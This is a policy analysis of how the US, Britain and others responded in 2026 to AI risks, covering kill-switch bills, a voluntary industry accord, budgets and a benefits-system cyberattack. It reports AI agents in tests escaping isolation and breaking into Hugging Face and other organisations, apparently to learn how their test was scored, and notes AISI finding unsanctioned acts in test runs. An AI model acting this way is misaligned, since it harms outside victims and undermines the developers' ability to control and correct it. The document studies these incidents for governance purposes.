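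None of these provides a quick and reliable way to stop an AI system inside the United States. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut off its electricity fast enough. If the company refused to act, the government would realistically have to go to court. Officials would also have to find the computers running the system, and backup generators might keep those computers going. In two recent events, data centres stayed on after losing their grid connection.

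The government also has little formal control before an emergency. Executive Order 14409 creates a voluntary arrangement for officials to examine the most capable models before release. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that the section creating this arrangement does not authorise compulsory licensing.

Some members of Congress want a dedicated power to shut down AI systems. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in July 2026, would require the largest developers to be able to cut off users or shut down a system. According to *The Law of Stop* (2026), it would also let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to do so. Colgan and his colleagues object that current proposals focus on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how anyone would carry out the order. Another weakness, which the European officials also ran into, is that the triggers are undefined. Bureau of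 AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a November 2026 post on a governance blog, made this complaint about Californian and federal proposals for emergency shutdowns, none of which was yet law.

Britain has similar gaps. Ministers can restrict exports of British technology, but according to Mondaq this would not directly stop a British company from using it at home. The Civil Contingencies Act of 2004 lets the government make temporary regulations in an emergency, though it doesn't mention AI. In May 2026 a group of MPs proposed a specific power to switch off data centres or AI systems that threatened a catastrophe. The proposal would have required data centres to install the necessary equipment and hold regular emergency exercises, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*.

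In September, the British government rejected the idea of a kill switch, arguing that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would achieve little if the model remained available elsewhere, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). This is a good argument about models running abroad, but the proposal's supporters also had in mind attacks launched from data centres in Britain, where a switch could be useful. An independent member of parliament in Australia introduced a kill-switch bill the same month, but it has not become law.

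### Forecasts that assume a warning shot

The US-based Forecasting Research Institute tried to measure how much a warning shot would change estimates of the danger. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) surveyed eight superforecasters, who have a strong record of short-term predictions, and eleven experts worried about AI. On average, the superforecasters put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.25 percent, and the experts at 17 percent. Both groups then estimated how likely various events were, and how likely extinction would be if each event happened.

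In the table below, "×2" means that the event would double the estimated risk of extinction, averaged across the group.

| Event | Superforecasters: chance | Superforecasters: change in risk | Experts: chance | Experts: change in risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030, AI systems prevent many people from voting, moving freely or reaching their money | 16% | ×13 | 37% | ×1.9 |
| By 2030, after a costly incident, developers or experts conclude that a top company's AI behaved deceptively | 32% | ×3.2 | 66% | ×1.1 |
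| By 2050, developers shut down an expensive AI system because it sought power | 38% | ×2.4 | 54% | ×1.4 |
| By 2050, AI kills over a million people by accident, and experts judge that the response has not noticeably reduced the risk | 6% | ×23 | Not asked | Not asked |

The thirteenfold increase comes almost entirely from one superforecaster, who would have raised their estimate from 0.1 to 10 percent. The other seven would on average have left theirs unchanged. For each question in the table that was put to experts, only five answered, and McCaslin and colleagues caution against giving the ratings much weight. The answers also date mostly from 2023, and by spring 2024 two of the superforecasters had roughly quadrupled their estimates of the risk of extinction.

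The survey also can't separate out how the forecasters expected governments to respond. A warning shot would be evidence that AI is dangerous, which should raise the estimated risk, but it might also lead governments to act, which should lower it. The table gives only the net effect. In an earlier study by the same institute, involving many of the same experts, the worried group thought a damaging AI incident would reduce the risk of extinction, mostly because they expected society to react. Different wording or the tiny samples may explain why the later survey found the opposite.

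The last row of the table explicitly mentions the response, but its 6 percent is the chance that AI kills more than a million people and the response then fails, so it doesn't show how likely the response is to fail after such a disaster. If the forecasters put the chance of the deaths at 8 percent, they expected the response to fail three times out of four, but if they put it at 30 percent, they expected failure only one time in five.

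## The United States after the AI agent incidents of 2026

On 11 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing began a three-day attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and on 21 July OpenAI announced that its agents were responsible. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, published an investigation on 26 August. OpenAI had meant to isolate some 1,200 agents, but they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. According to METR, the attack's main purpose seemed to be to learn how the test's scoring worked.

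Other companies then reported their own incidents. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April. Code from one model had run on 15 outside computers. Anthropic reported a fourth case in September, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* mentions a similar testing incident at Meta. Google has also disclosed unauthorised access.

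These were control incidents, since nobody had told the agents to attack anyone, and they did little harm compared with the disasters in earlier sections. PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House's Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* reported that some of the target organisations never noticed the attacks. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) said in November that no incident the companies had recently disclosed had caused widespread deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. The incidents also left nothing to film, unlike the *Exxon Valdez* spill.

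### What governments were doing before July

The US government had changed its approach to AI before any of the incidents became public. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) dates the shift to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented cyber capabilities. Officials then worried mainly about AI-enabled attacks rather than control incidents.

On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up voluntary review of models before release. Developers may give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before a wider release, according to Mondaq's *AI* (2026). Classified tests determine which models qualify.

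The administration nevertheless began to influence who could use new models. Later in June the Commerce Department issued the export-control order that led Anthropic to switch off Mythos and Fable. The White House then asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a few government-approved partners (Gold, 2026, *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told his staff that officials were approving access "customer by customer". OpenAI agreed, but said in a statement that this was a short-term step (The National, 2026, *OpenAI acquiesces to White House AI worries about GPT 5.6*).

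In July, CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) that the government was deciding which companies could use the latest models. The report relied on two unnamed people, and a White House official denied that the government approves releases. Both accounts could be accurate, because approving a list of customers is different from approving a release. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says a new licensing bill would formalise the administration's "current approach", which probably refers to this practice of deciding who gets access. The practice currently has a weak legal basis.

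No law required OpenAI to agree to the request, but the Commerce Department had just forced its main rival to withdraw two models, so OpenAI had good reason to comply. The practice therefore seems to depend on informal requests and the possibility of an export-control order. Brad Carson, who runs a political group that campaigns for AI safety, told CNN that the approach was "ad hoc, personalized, opaque, possibly lawless". The White House finished a written framework for testing models in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups asked for the framework to be published. The large companies had read it, but most open-source developers had not.

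Three states had gone further. California and New York passed laws in late 2025 that make the largest developers publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. Illinois added yearly independent audits. Its bill, SB 315, covers developers with revenues above $500 million and passed the state Senate 52 to 5 in May 2026, according to NPR Illinois' *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (2026). Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* reports that the state House then approved it unanimously. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists all three laws as enacted.

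OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill. The Trump administration opposed state regulation in general, and in December 2025 the president had ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they considered onerous, according to *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026).

### From the first bills to the accord

Members of Congress responded to OpenAI's disclosure with a bill within two days. At a House hearing on 22 July, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, cited the disclosure as proof that the government needed to test AI models. On 23 July he and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act. It would require developers to report safety incidents and submit to outside review, and would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a company's AI development in response to an "imminent catastrophic risk".

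However, the FRONTIER Act came from a 269-page draft that Obernolte and Trahan had released on 4 June, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, so it was not a response to the Hugging Face attack. In Kingdon's terms, the solution was ready when the problem arose. The AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to be able to shut their systems down, also appeared on 23 July, with one sponsor from each party. Work on it probably began before OpenAI's announcement too, though two days is enough time to write a short bill.

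Outside Congress, the incident caused less alarm than one might expect. A Los Angeles Times columnist complained in *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) that people were largely treating it as "a giant oopsie we can learn from".

More proposals followed in September. Bernie Sanders, an independent senator, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, announced a bill to permanently ban the development of superintelligent AI. The Stop Rogue AI Act, another bipartisan proposal, was a more direct response, because its sponsors cited Hugging Face. It would ask the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, to develop ways to track AI agents and monitor what they do. Senate negotiators were also working on a draft that would let the government block unsafe models but would override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill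 would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

In September Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the break-in. On 30 September an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. Axios reported that the FTC's investigation began before OpenAI's disclosure, so the Hugging Face attack can't have prompted it.

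The argument intensified in the second week of September, when an Anthropic researcher resigned and warned that AI could "kill us all in a decade". On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower development. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed with him, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Two days later Trump dismissed their appeals and called the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax". Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said that Congress could not rush AI legislation. By 17 September eleven AI bills had cleared a House committee, but the full House had not voted on any of them.

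On 29 September Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being his new name for AI. The companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) accepted four layers of control:

1. Monitor what models can do and how they behave during training and use, and make sure they don't hack into other systems.
2. Give an internal team the job of checking that this monitoring works.
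3. Hire an independent auditor or evaluator to check it as well.
4. Have an independent committee of the board receive the findings and see that the company fixes any problems.

The accord carries no penalties and doesn't require companies to publish the audits. It also doesn't name a common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so each company can choose its own auditor and decide what the audit covers. The signatories did promise to meet regularly to agree on standards. By contrast, the inspection body that American nuclear operators set up after Three Mile Island had a common rating scale and an insurer that read its reports.

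The law firm Crowell & Moring saw the accord as a retreat. According to its *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), in June the president had wanted the government itself to examine new models before release, but he now favoured "self-policing". This is a fair description of the government's role, but the accord also covers training, which the June order did not, and most of the break-ins happened while companies were still testing their models.

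### From the accord to December

On 4 October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force of senior officials to coordinate federal policy and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. Its vice chair, Scott Kupor, argued that slowing American AI would not stop other countries. But he said the government would not "just sit around and wait" for companies to vouch for themselves, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. On 16 October NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA (which protects civilian networks) issued recommended practices on control incidents.

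Some Republicans in Congress also moved toward regulation. Brett Guthrie, who chaired the House committee responsible for the FRONTIER Act, said he supported a kill switch for models that "go rogue" (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*). Hashim and Irwin expected none of the bills to pass in 2026. One obstacle was a dispute over whether federal law should override state laws. Obernolte's original bill would have overridden them, which many Democrats refused to accept.

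The elections of 3 November gave Democrats control of both houses of Congress from January. They won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). In the same month, members of both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Its jobs will include quickly finding out what happened when an AI system malfunctions, and advising Congress.

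On 18 November California published a report commissioned by Governor Gavin Newsom. It calls for independent monitors inside AI companies and for state powers to order emergency shutdowns and to cap "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build more powerful successors. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, promised to work on the proposals with the legislature from January. In *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), Hashim argues that the states are now the best hope for fast action.

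On 3 December, the Super Intelligence Force and the six companies met and set dates for carrying out the accord. The companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Hashim and his colleagues describe 31 December as a deadline set by the Force. A company that misses it faces no penalty but will have broken a specific public promise.

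### The SAFE AI, MONITOR and FRONTIER bills

By early December, members of Congress had published three detailed plans for regulating frontier AI. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models evaluated, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stricter state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable change in what is politically acceptable.

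| | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
| Who examines models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main check on release | Power to block a dangerous model | Licence needed for every advanced model | Government safety standards, with power to block |
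| AI systems that do AI research | Disclosure and audits | | Possible limits on the pace of progress, and required human oversight |

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. It would require tests before a company uses a model internally, which matters because the models that broke into outside organisations were often still in testing. It would make developers liable when their models harm outsiders through actions nobody intended. It would also let CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, limit how fast a company's AI capabilities grow. Hashim thinks this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

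The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. If it passed, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of its other provisions would take effect only after 18 months. Hashim considers this a very long wait given the speed of AI progress.

Passing any of the three would require Republican votes. A bill usually needs 60 votes in the Senate, so the Democrats would need four Republicans. Overriding a presidential veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, so they would need eleven Republicans in the Senate and about 31 in the House. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks 60 Senate votes are within reach but that a strong bill would probably not get enough votes to override a veto. He sees a better chance for narrower measures that both parties like, such as mandatory incident reporting, whistleblower protection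 and possibly kill switches. Congress could also attach AI provisions to spending or defence bills that a president is reluctant to veto.

### What is binding

The table below sorts the main measures. Those above the Kill Switch Act came before OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July.

| Measure | Date | Status | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| California and New York laws | Late 2025 | Enacted | Prevention and preparedness |
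| Illinois audit law | Passed May 2026 | Enacted | Prevention |
| Government review before release | 2 June | Ordered, but voluntary for companies | Prevention |
| Export-control order to Anthropic | June | Ordered | Prevention |
| Limits on access to GPT-5.6 | June | Voluntary, at the government's request | Prevention |
| AI Kill Switch Act | 23 July | Proposed | Preparedness |
| FRONTIER Act | 23 July, revised in November | Proposed | Prevention and preparedness |
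| Ban on superintelligence | Announced 3 September | Proposed | Prevention |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Announced 9 September | Proposed | Preparedness |
| White House Accord | 29 September | Voluntary | Prevention |
| Super Intelligence Force | 4 October | Ordered | Preparedness |
| NIST, NSA and CISA practices | 16 October | Voluntary | Preparedness |
| California monitors and shutdown orders | 18 November | Proposed | Prevention and emergency response |
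| MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts | Early December | Proposed | Prevention and emergency response |
| Auditors in place by 31 December | 3 December | Voluntary | Prevention |

All the frontier AI laws in this table predate the incidents. The only new measure the president ordered, the Super Intelligence Force, binds officials rather than companies. The FTC and Senate inquiries could still lead to penalties or new laws, but they don't yet require any company to change how it works.

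Most of the AI proposals are at least partly preventive, which is unusual. After the anthrax letters and COVID-19, American governments concentrated on preparedness and spent very little on prevention. One likely reason for the difference is that a control incident starts inside a company that the government can identify and regulate, whereas nobody knew where the next anthrax letter or virus would come from. Another is that the proposals would cost the Treasury very little, because the companies would pay for most of the work.

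### Money for CAISI

CAISI was called the AI Safety Institute until 2025. It received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. That amount was a maximum, since the spending agreement, as quoted by Federal Budget IQ, gave CAISI "up to" $10 million.

Calls for more money also began before the incidents. On 25 June a House committee approved Obernolte's bill to make CAISI permanent, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill authorises $20 million a year. At the same session Obernolte proposed raising this to $100 million, but he withdrew the amendment because he couldn't yet tell how much CAISI would need. The day after OpenAI's disclosure he repeated the $100 million figure, and Trump's science adviser,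 Michael Kratsios, agreed that CAISI could use more resources. An authorisation only permits spending, so Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate law.

Congress had not done so by early December. It had passed none of its regular spending bills when fiscal 2027 began on 1 October, and a temporary law funded programmes until 11 December, largely at 2026 levels, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request*. The report covers military construction, but such stopgaps normally fund the whole government, so CAISI has probably continued at about $10 million a year.

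The budget outlook for NIST, CAISI's parent agency, is poor. Before the incidents, the president proposed cutting NIST by $993 million and CISA by $707 million, according to FedScoop's *White House sets $75.7B topline IT budget for fiscal 2027*. Congress has rejected similar cuts before, but the Senate Appropriations Committee's bill would give NIST $1.1 billion, down from $1.85 billion in 2026, according to the committee's summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*. The summary doesn't give a figure for CAISI, which is so small that its budget could rise tenfold while NIST's fell.

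The same Senate bill would raise the budget of the bureau that enforces export controls by 76 percent, from $235 million to $414.2 million. The bureau's AI work is mainly about keeping advanced chips out of China, which has little to do with agents escaping from tests. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that the government's plans to spend $5 billion on using AI in scientific research also came up at the 22 July hearing where Kratsios discussed CAISI's needs.

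President Bush approved $2.9 billion for defense against bioterrorism less than four months after the first anthrax letters. More than four months after OpenAI's disclosure, there had been no comparable jump in spending on AI safety, so there was no increase that could later be lost to neglect.

### Public opinion before and after July

Most Americans were worried about AI well before the agent incidents. In July 2023, a YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, a group that favours regulation, found that 72 percent of voters preferred to slow AI development and 8 percent to speed it up. In a Gallup poll in the spring of 2025, 80 percent of respondents said the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this meant developing AI more slowly, as did 79 percent of Republicans.

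AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports a September 2026 poll, taken after the incidents, in which 64 percent of Americans said AI was developing "too fast". Wiblin cites an undated figure of 67 percent, with 2 percent answering "too slowly". He also writes that four in five Americans want to keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly as a result. That figure closely matches Gallup's and probably comes from its 2025 survey, in which case it can't be used to measure the effect of the incidents.

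The questions in these polls differed, so the small gaps between their results mean little. But the results do rule out a sudden shift from complacency to alarm in July 2026. If anything changed, it was probably how much people cared. In an NBC exit poll in November, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. This matters because the research on disaster spending shows that politicians get little reward for protecting people unless voters take it into account. But the question combined AI with data centres, so someone angry about an electricity bill would have given the same answer as someone afraid of rogue agents. Wiblin ranks AI only about fourth or fifth among the reasons for the Democrats' victory.

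### How much the incidents caused

The break-ins disclosed in the summer clearly influenced some of the measures. The sponsors of the Stop Rogue AI Act cited Hugging Face, and the accord asks companies to make sure that their models don't hack into other systems. The controls the companies promised on 3 December are also meant to prevent unexpected access to computer systems.

Other influences are harder to separate from the incidents. Company leaders' appeals in September drew far more attention than the first disclosure, but the incidents may have helped persuade those leaders to speak. The companies also have their own interests. In the autumn, Anthropic gave members of Congress a draft bill that would override some state laws. According to Baker Botts, under the draft the government could stop a model only through a federal court, and only if it could foresee the model soon causing over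 $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The break-ins did far less harm than that, although officials could argue that an agent outside its developer's control might do much worse next time. In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi objected that the draft was weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan had already introduced.

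By November, much of the alarm was about recursive self-improvement. Hashim and colleagues trace this concern to a report suggesting that AI had dramatically accelerated Anthropic's research. The concern, rather than the Hugging Face attack, best explains why the California proposals, the SAFE AI Act and the revised FRONTIER Act all deal with AI systems that do AI research.

Concern about electricity and jobs also helped to make AI an election issue, but remedies for those problems would not stop an agent from breaking into a computer network. Seven technology companies had already promised in March to pay for the power their data centres use. In October Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, proposed a public jobs programme for people who lose work to AI.

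The Nvidia scandal came too late to explain the accord or the earlier bills. On 29 October the *New York Times* reported that American intelligence officials believed a woman close to Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, was a Chinese intelligence asset. Huang resigned in November and returned eleven days later, after Trump lobbied the board. The scandal led members of both parties to demand tighter controls on chip exports. It may also have helped the frontier AI bills, because Senator Elizabeth Warren cited Huang's conduct as evidence that the industry could not regulate itself.

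The incidents therefore probably sped up a change that Mythos had already begun, and gave it a new focus on what AI agents do without instructions. They were not a big enough shock to overcome a hostile president or a slow legislature. In November the forecaster Nate Silver predicted, with medium confidence, that one major AI disruption to a sector such as banking or aviation would make politicians accept much stronger measures very quickly.

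## Other governments after the AI incidents of 2026

Most of the companies whose agents broke out of their tests are American, so other governments have less power over them than the US government does. Their circumstances also differed. Britain found misbehaviour in its own tests and later suffered a large cyberattack. In Australia, an AI agent got into a government portal. The European Union was about to gain new powers over AI developers when OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face.

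### British warnings before the attack

The AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced AI for the British government, found unsanctioned acts in 10 of 122 test runs, or about 8 percent. With so few runs, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 15 percent. The rate in ordinary use might differ, because testers tend to choose tasks that give a model the chance to misbehave. Still, the result suggests that such acts are more than flukes. But laboratory tests harm no one and rarely make headlines, so their findings put little pressure on politicians.

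Yvette Cooper, the British Foreign Secretary, wrote in an essay for the think tank Chatham House that governments must not wait for a disaster before acting on AI, as they did with nuclear weapons, which came under international control only after the world had seen their power. Statement's *British Foreign Secretary Warns of Hiroshima Moment for AI* reports that she wants global rules, with the United States and China taking part. Chatham House had warned in March 2026 that real progress might become politically possible only after a crisis.

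Hiroshima is an even worse model than Cooper implied. The talks that followed it failed, and the first treaty limiting nuclear tests came eighteen years later. A government that waited for an AI Hiroshima could not count on getting rules afterwards.

Ministers did not introduce binding rules for AI developers after Cooper's argument. In September the government rejected a proposed kill switch. In October Collins (2026) reported in *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister* that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, wanted more done about unauthorised activity by AI agents.

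### Money in the October Budget

The government did find new money. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), published on 24 October, lists four main items for security:

- £165 million for biosecurity, of which £100 million is for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats
- £120 million more for AISI
- £70 million for a centre that will use AI to find weaknesses in the computer systems of critical infrastructure and businesses
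- £60 million for a "National Cyber Shield", which will use AI agents for defence

Together these come to £415 million, the same total given in *Budget Bytes*, a summary by the industry association techUK. The Prime Minister's Office later gave a figure of £500 million, which also covers protection for schools, hospitals and councils. *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) puts the whole AI package at more than £700 million, which includes support for British technology firms.

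Of the security money, only the £120 million for AISI (29 percent) pays for testing AI models. The rest pays for defences against people or systems that might misuse them. AISI has no legal power to make a developer change a model or delay its release.

It is hard to tell how much the agent incidents influenced the Budget. The Treasury announced the package three months after OpenAI's disclosure and a month before the November attack, and justified the spending by citing cyber, biological and emerging AI-enabled threats. The largest item concerns biology, which had nothing to do with the break-ins. techUK had also asked for more AISI funding in its submission to the Treasury.

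Even so, Britain moved faster than the United States. CAISI, the American counterpart to AISI, has roughly one-eighth of AISI's annual budget, according to the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). At its current funding, CAISI would take more than a decade to receive as much as AISI's budget increase.

OpenAI and Anthropic will also give the new biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in credits for using their models, twice what the British government is spending on it, though the credits probably cost the companies less than their face value. The arrangement makes the laboratory partly dependent on companies whose models another part of the government is testing.

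### The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions

The Department for Work and Pensions pays state pensions and most working-age benefits, and spends more than any other British department. On the evening of Thursday 26 November it detected an attack on its systems and took several online services down as a precaution. On Saturday it confirmed that someone had deliberately tried to gain unauthorised access, according to ABC News' *UK's biggest-spending government department hit by a cyberattack* (2026).

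Much of the visible disruption therefore came from the precaution. LBC's *Universal Credit system back online after cyber attack* reports that the department kept making about 2.5 million payments a day, worth some £1.3 billion. But people could not use their online accounts for Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, which 8.4 million people were receiving in August. The department assigned 600 extra staff to its helplines.

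Universal Credit accounts came back on 2 December, although new claimants still had to prove their identity by phone or in person. Accounts for state pensions and child maintenance returned about a week after the attack, according to LBC's *State pensions and child maintenance back online after cyber attack on DWP*. The department promised to backdate delayed claims and not to penalise people who missed appointments because of the disruption.

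Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July, told MPs that the government had carried out a "well-rehearsed plan" (LBC's *Cyber attack on DWP was 'AI-enabled', says Burnham*). If he was right, the rehearsals helped more than the 2016 pandemic exercise did, perhaps because a government can take a website offline without a new stockpile or law.

### What officials confirmed about AI

On 30 November, Burnham discussed the attack before the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs that questions the prime minister. He first said that its speed and nature "does indicate" the use of AI tools, and later in the same answer said "we are confirming that it was an AI-enabled attack." Martin (2026) notes in *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* that other official statements that day were more cautious. Downing Street said only that the evidence "suggested" AI tools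 had been used.

Pat McFadden, the UK Work and Pensions Secretary, told the Commons that the government believed the DWP benefits hack was "deliberate and malicious" and that AI tools had enabled it. He declined to name an attacker (Constantin, 2026, *UK PM Andy Burnham says AI tools enabled the DWP benefits hack*).

| Question | Official position in the first week |
|---|---|
| Was the attack deliberate? | Yes |
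| Did AI play a part? | Yes, according to Burnham and McFadden, though Downing Street was more cautious |
| Did AI help human hackers, or did an agent carry out the attack? | Not stated |
| Which AI tools or methods? | Not disclosed |
| Who was responsible? | No suspect named |
| Which agency concluded that AI was involved? | Not disclosed |
| Did anyone take personal data? | No evidence of it so far, though some affected systems held such data |
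| What did it cost? | No estimate by 3 December |

The last answer comes from UK Parliament's *Department for Work and Pensions* (2026), a written reply to an MP.

The public evidence for AI's involvement is thin. An attack that moves faster than a person can type suggests automation, but not necessarily AI, since hackers have used automated tools for decades. Burnham gave no timings or technical details that would let outsiders distinguish between the two. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* rightly warns against treating the government's assessment as a finished forensic finding.

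Other evidence makes the claim plausible. Since September the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency, had seen a marked rise in attacks that use "agentic offensive frameworks". These connect an AI model to ordinary hacking tools, which lets the model plan an attack and adjust each step to the result of the last. The NCSC said that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses and had gained no new abilities, but that AI had made their attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent.

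Burnham added that the NCSC had recorded more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Some of that increase may reflect better detection or more reporting, since organisations were much more alert to AI by then. The statistic is also not evidence of what happened at one department.

If McFadden was right about malice, this was an AI-enabled attack, not a control incident. The anthrax investigation is a reason not to base policy on early guesses about the culprit. Canada's government may face the same problem. ThreatRoundup's *UK Prime Minister Says the DWP Hack Was AI-Enabled* (2026) reports that Canada made a similar claim about a breach of its export-permit system.

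### Britain's response at home

Burnham's first measures dealt with the government's own defences. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists an urgent investigation into the cause, an expert-led review at DWP, and a rapid review of cyber defences in every department. Burnham will also chair a new cabinet committee on the opportunities and risks of AI.

Some of this repeats earlier work. In January the government had published a cyber plan for its own departments, admitting that years of effort had failed and that it could not meet a 2030 target for securing them. A second plan, for businesses and the public, had been delayed repeatedly, and ministers now intended to publish it on 9 December. Martin also notes that it is unclear how the new investigation differs from the normal procedure after a government cyber incident.

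The main legislative response is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It would set stricter rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, and extend the rules to data centres and companies that manage other organisations' computers. Those covered would have to report serious attacks within 24 hours and could face larger fines for poor security.

Ministers had introduced the bill in November 2025, a year before the attack. In Kingdon's terms, the bill was an existing solution and the attack was a new problem to attach it to. It fit the problem poorly because it did not cover government departments like DWP. Ministers promised an amendment, but it would commit them only to reviewing whether government services should follow the new rules.

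None of these measures restricts AI developers. Fixing known weaknesses makes a department safer whether or not an attacker uses AI, so defence was a sensible response to an attacker nobody could identify. But it would do little about an agent that escapes from a company's own tests.

### The Manchester Compact

Burnham did have a proposal for developers, but it was for an international agreement. Britain chairs the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027. He wants its leaders to sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI, based on four principles:

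1. AI systems do what people want, and people can tell when something goes wrong and intervene.
2. Developers tell governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
4. AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

The argument for the compact came mainly from AISI. In a letter published on the day Burnham spoke, its leaders said that AI might soon improve at a pace that people could not oversee. They said they were "highly uncertain" about this, but found no reliable evidence that current safety methods would work on much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

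The letter's evidence was about AI companies using AI to build their next models. Anthropic's model, Claude, led 26 percent of the company's research work in August under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. At OpenAI, the average researcher directed AI agents that did almost six eight-hour days' worth of work every day. According to a summary by the Russian business outlet Inc. Russia, AISI acknowledged that much of this data came from the developers' own estimates and that shortages of computing power or training data could slow progress.

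ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that tests by the UK's AI Security Institute once found that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete alone was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the estimate had fallen to under five months, and later models were improving even faster.

The DWP attack and the compact therefore concerned different dangers. The attack probably involved people using AI to break into a system, whereas the letter was about developers losing control of their own systems. Burnham presented both on the same afternoon. A dramatic event can draw attention to a related but different problem, much as the anthrax letters led the United States to buy smallpox vaccine. If investigators later find that AI played only a small part in the attack, people may wrongly dismiss AISI's warning as a result.

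The G20 has the advantage that both the United States and China are members. But it works by consensus, its declarations are not binding, and, unlike the IAEA, it has no permanent staff of engineers and lawyers to draft an agreement. AISI will have to do much of the drafting. It planned to publish details of new standards before the G20 summit in Miami that December, and Burnham offered AISI's help to other countries.

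American opposition is a bigger obstacle. Trump said in September that a strong and smart president was the only guardrail AI needed. Burnham therefore also approached the companies directly. He spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 28 November and planned to call the head of OpenAI. He admitted that the world could not wait for the leaders' summit in November 2027.

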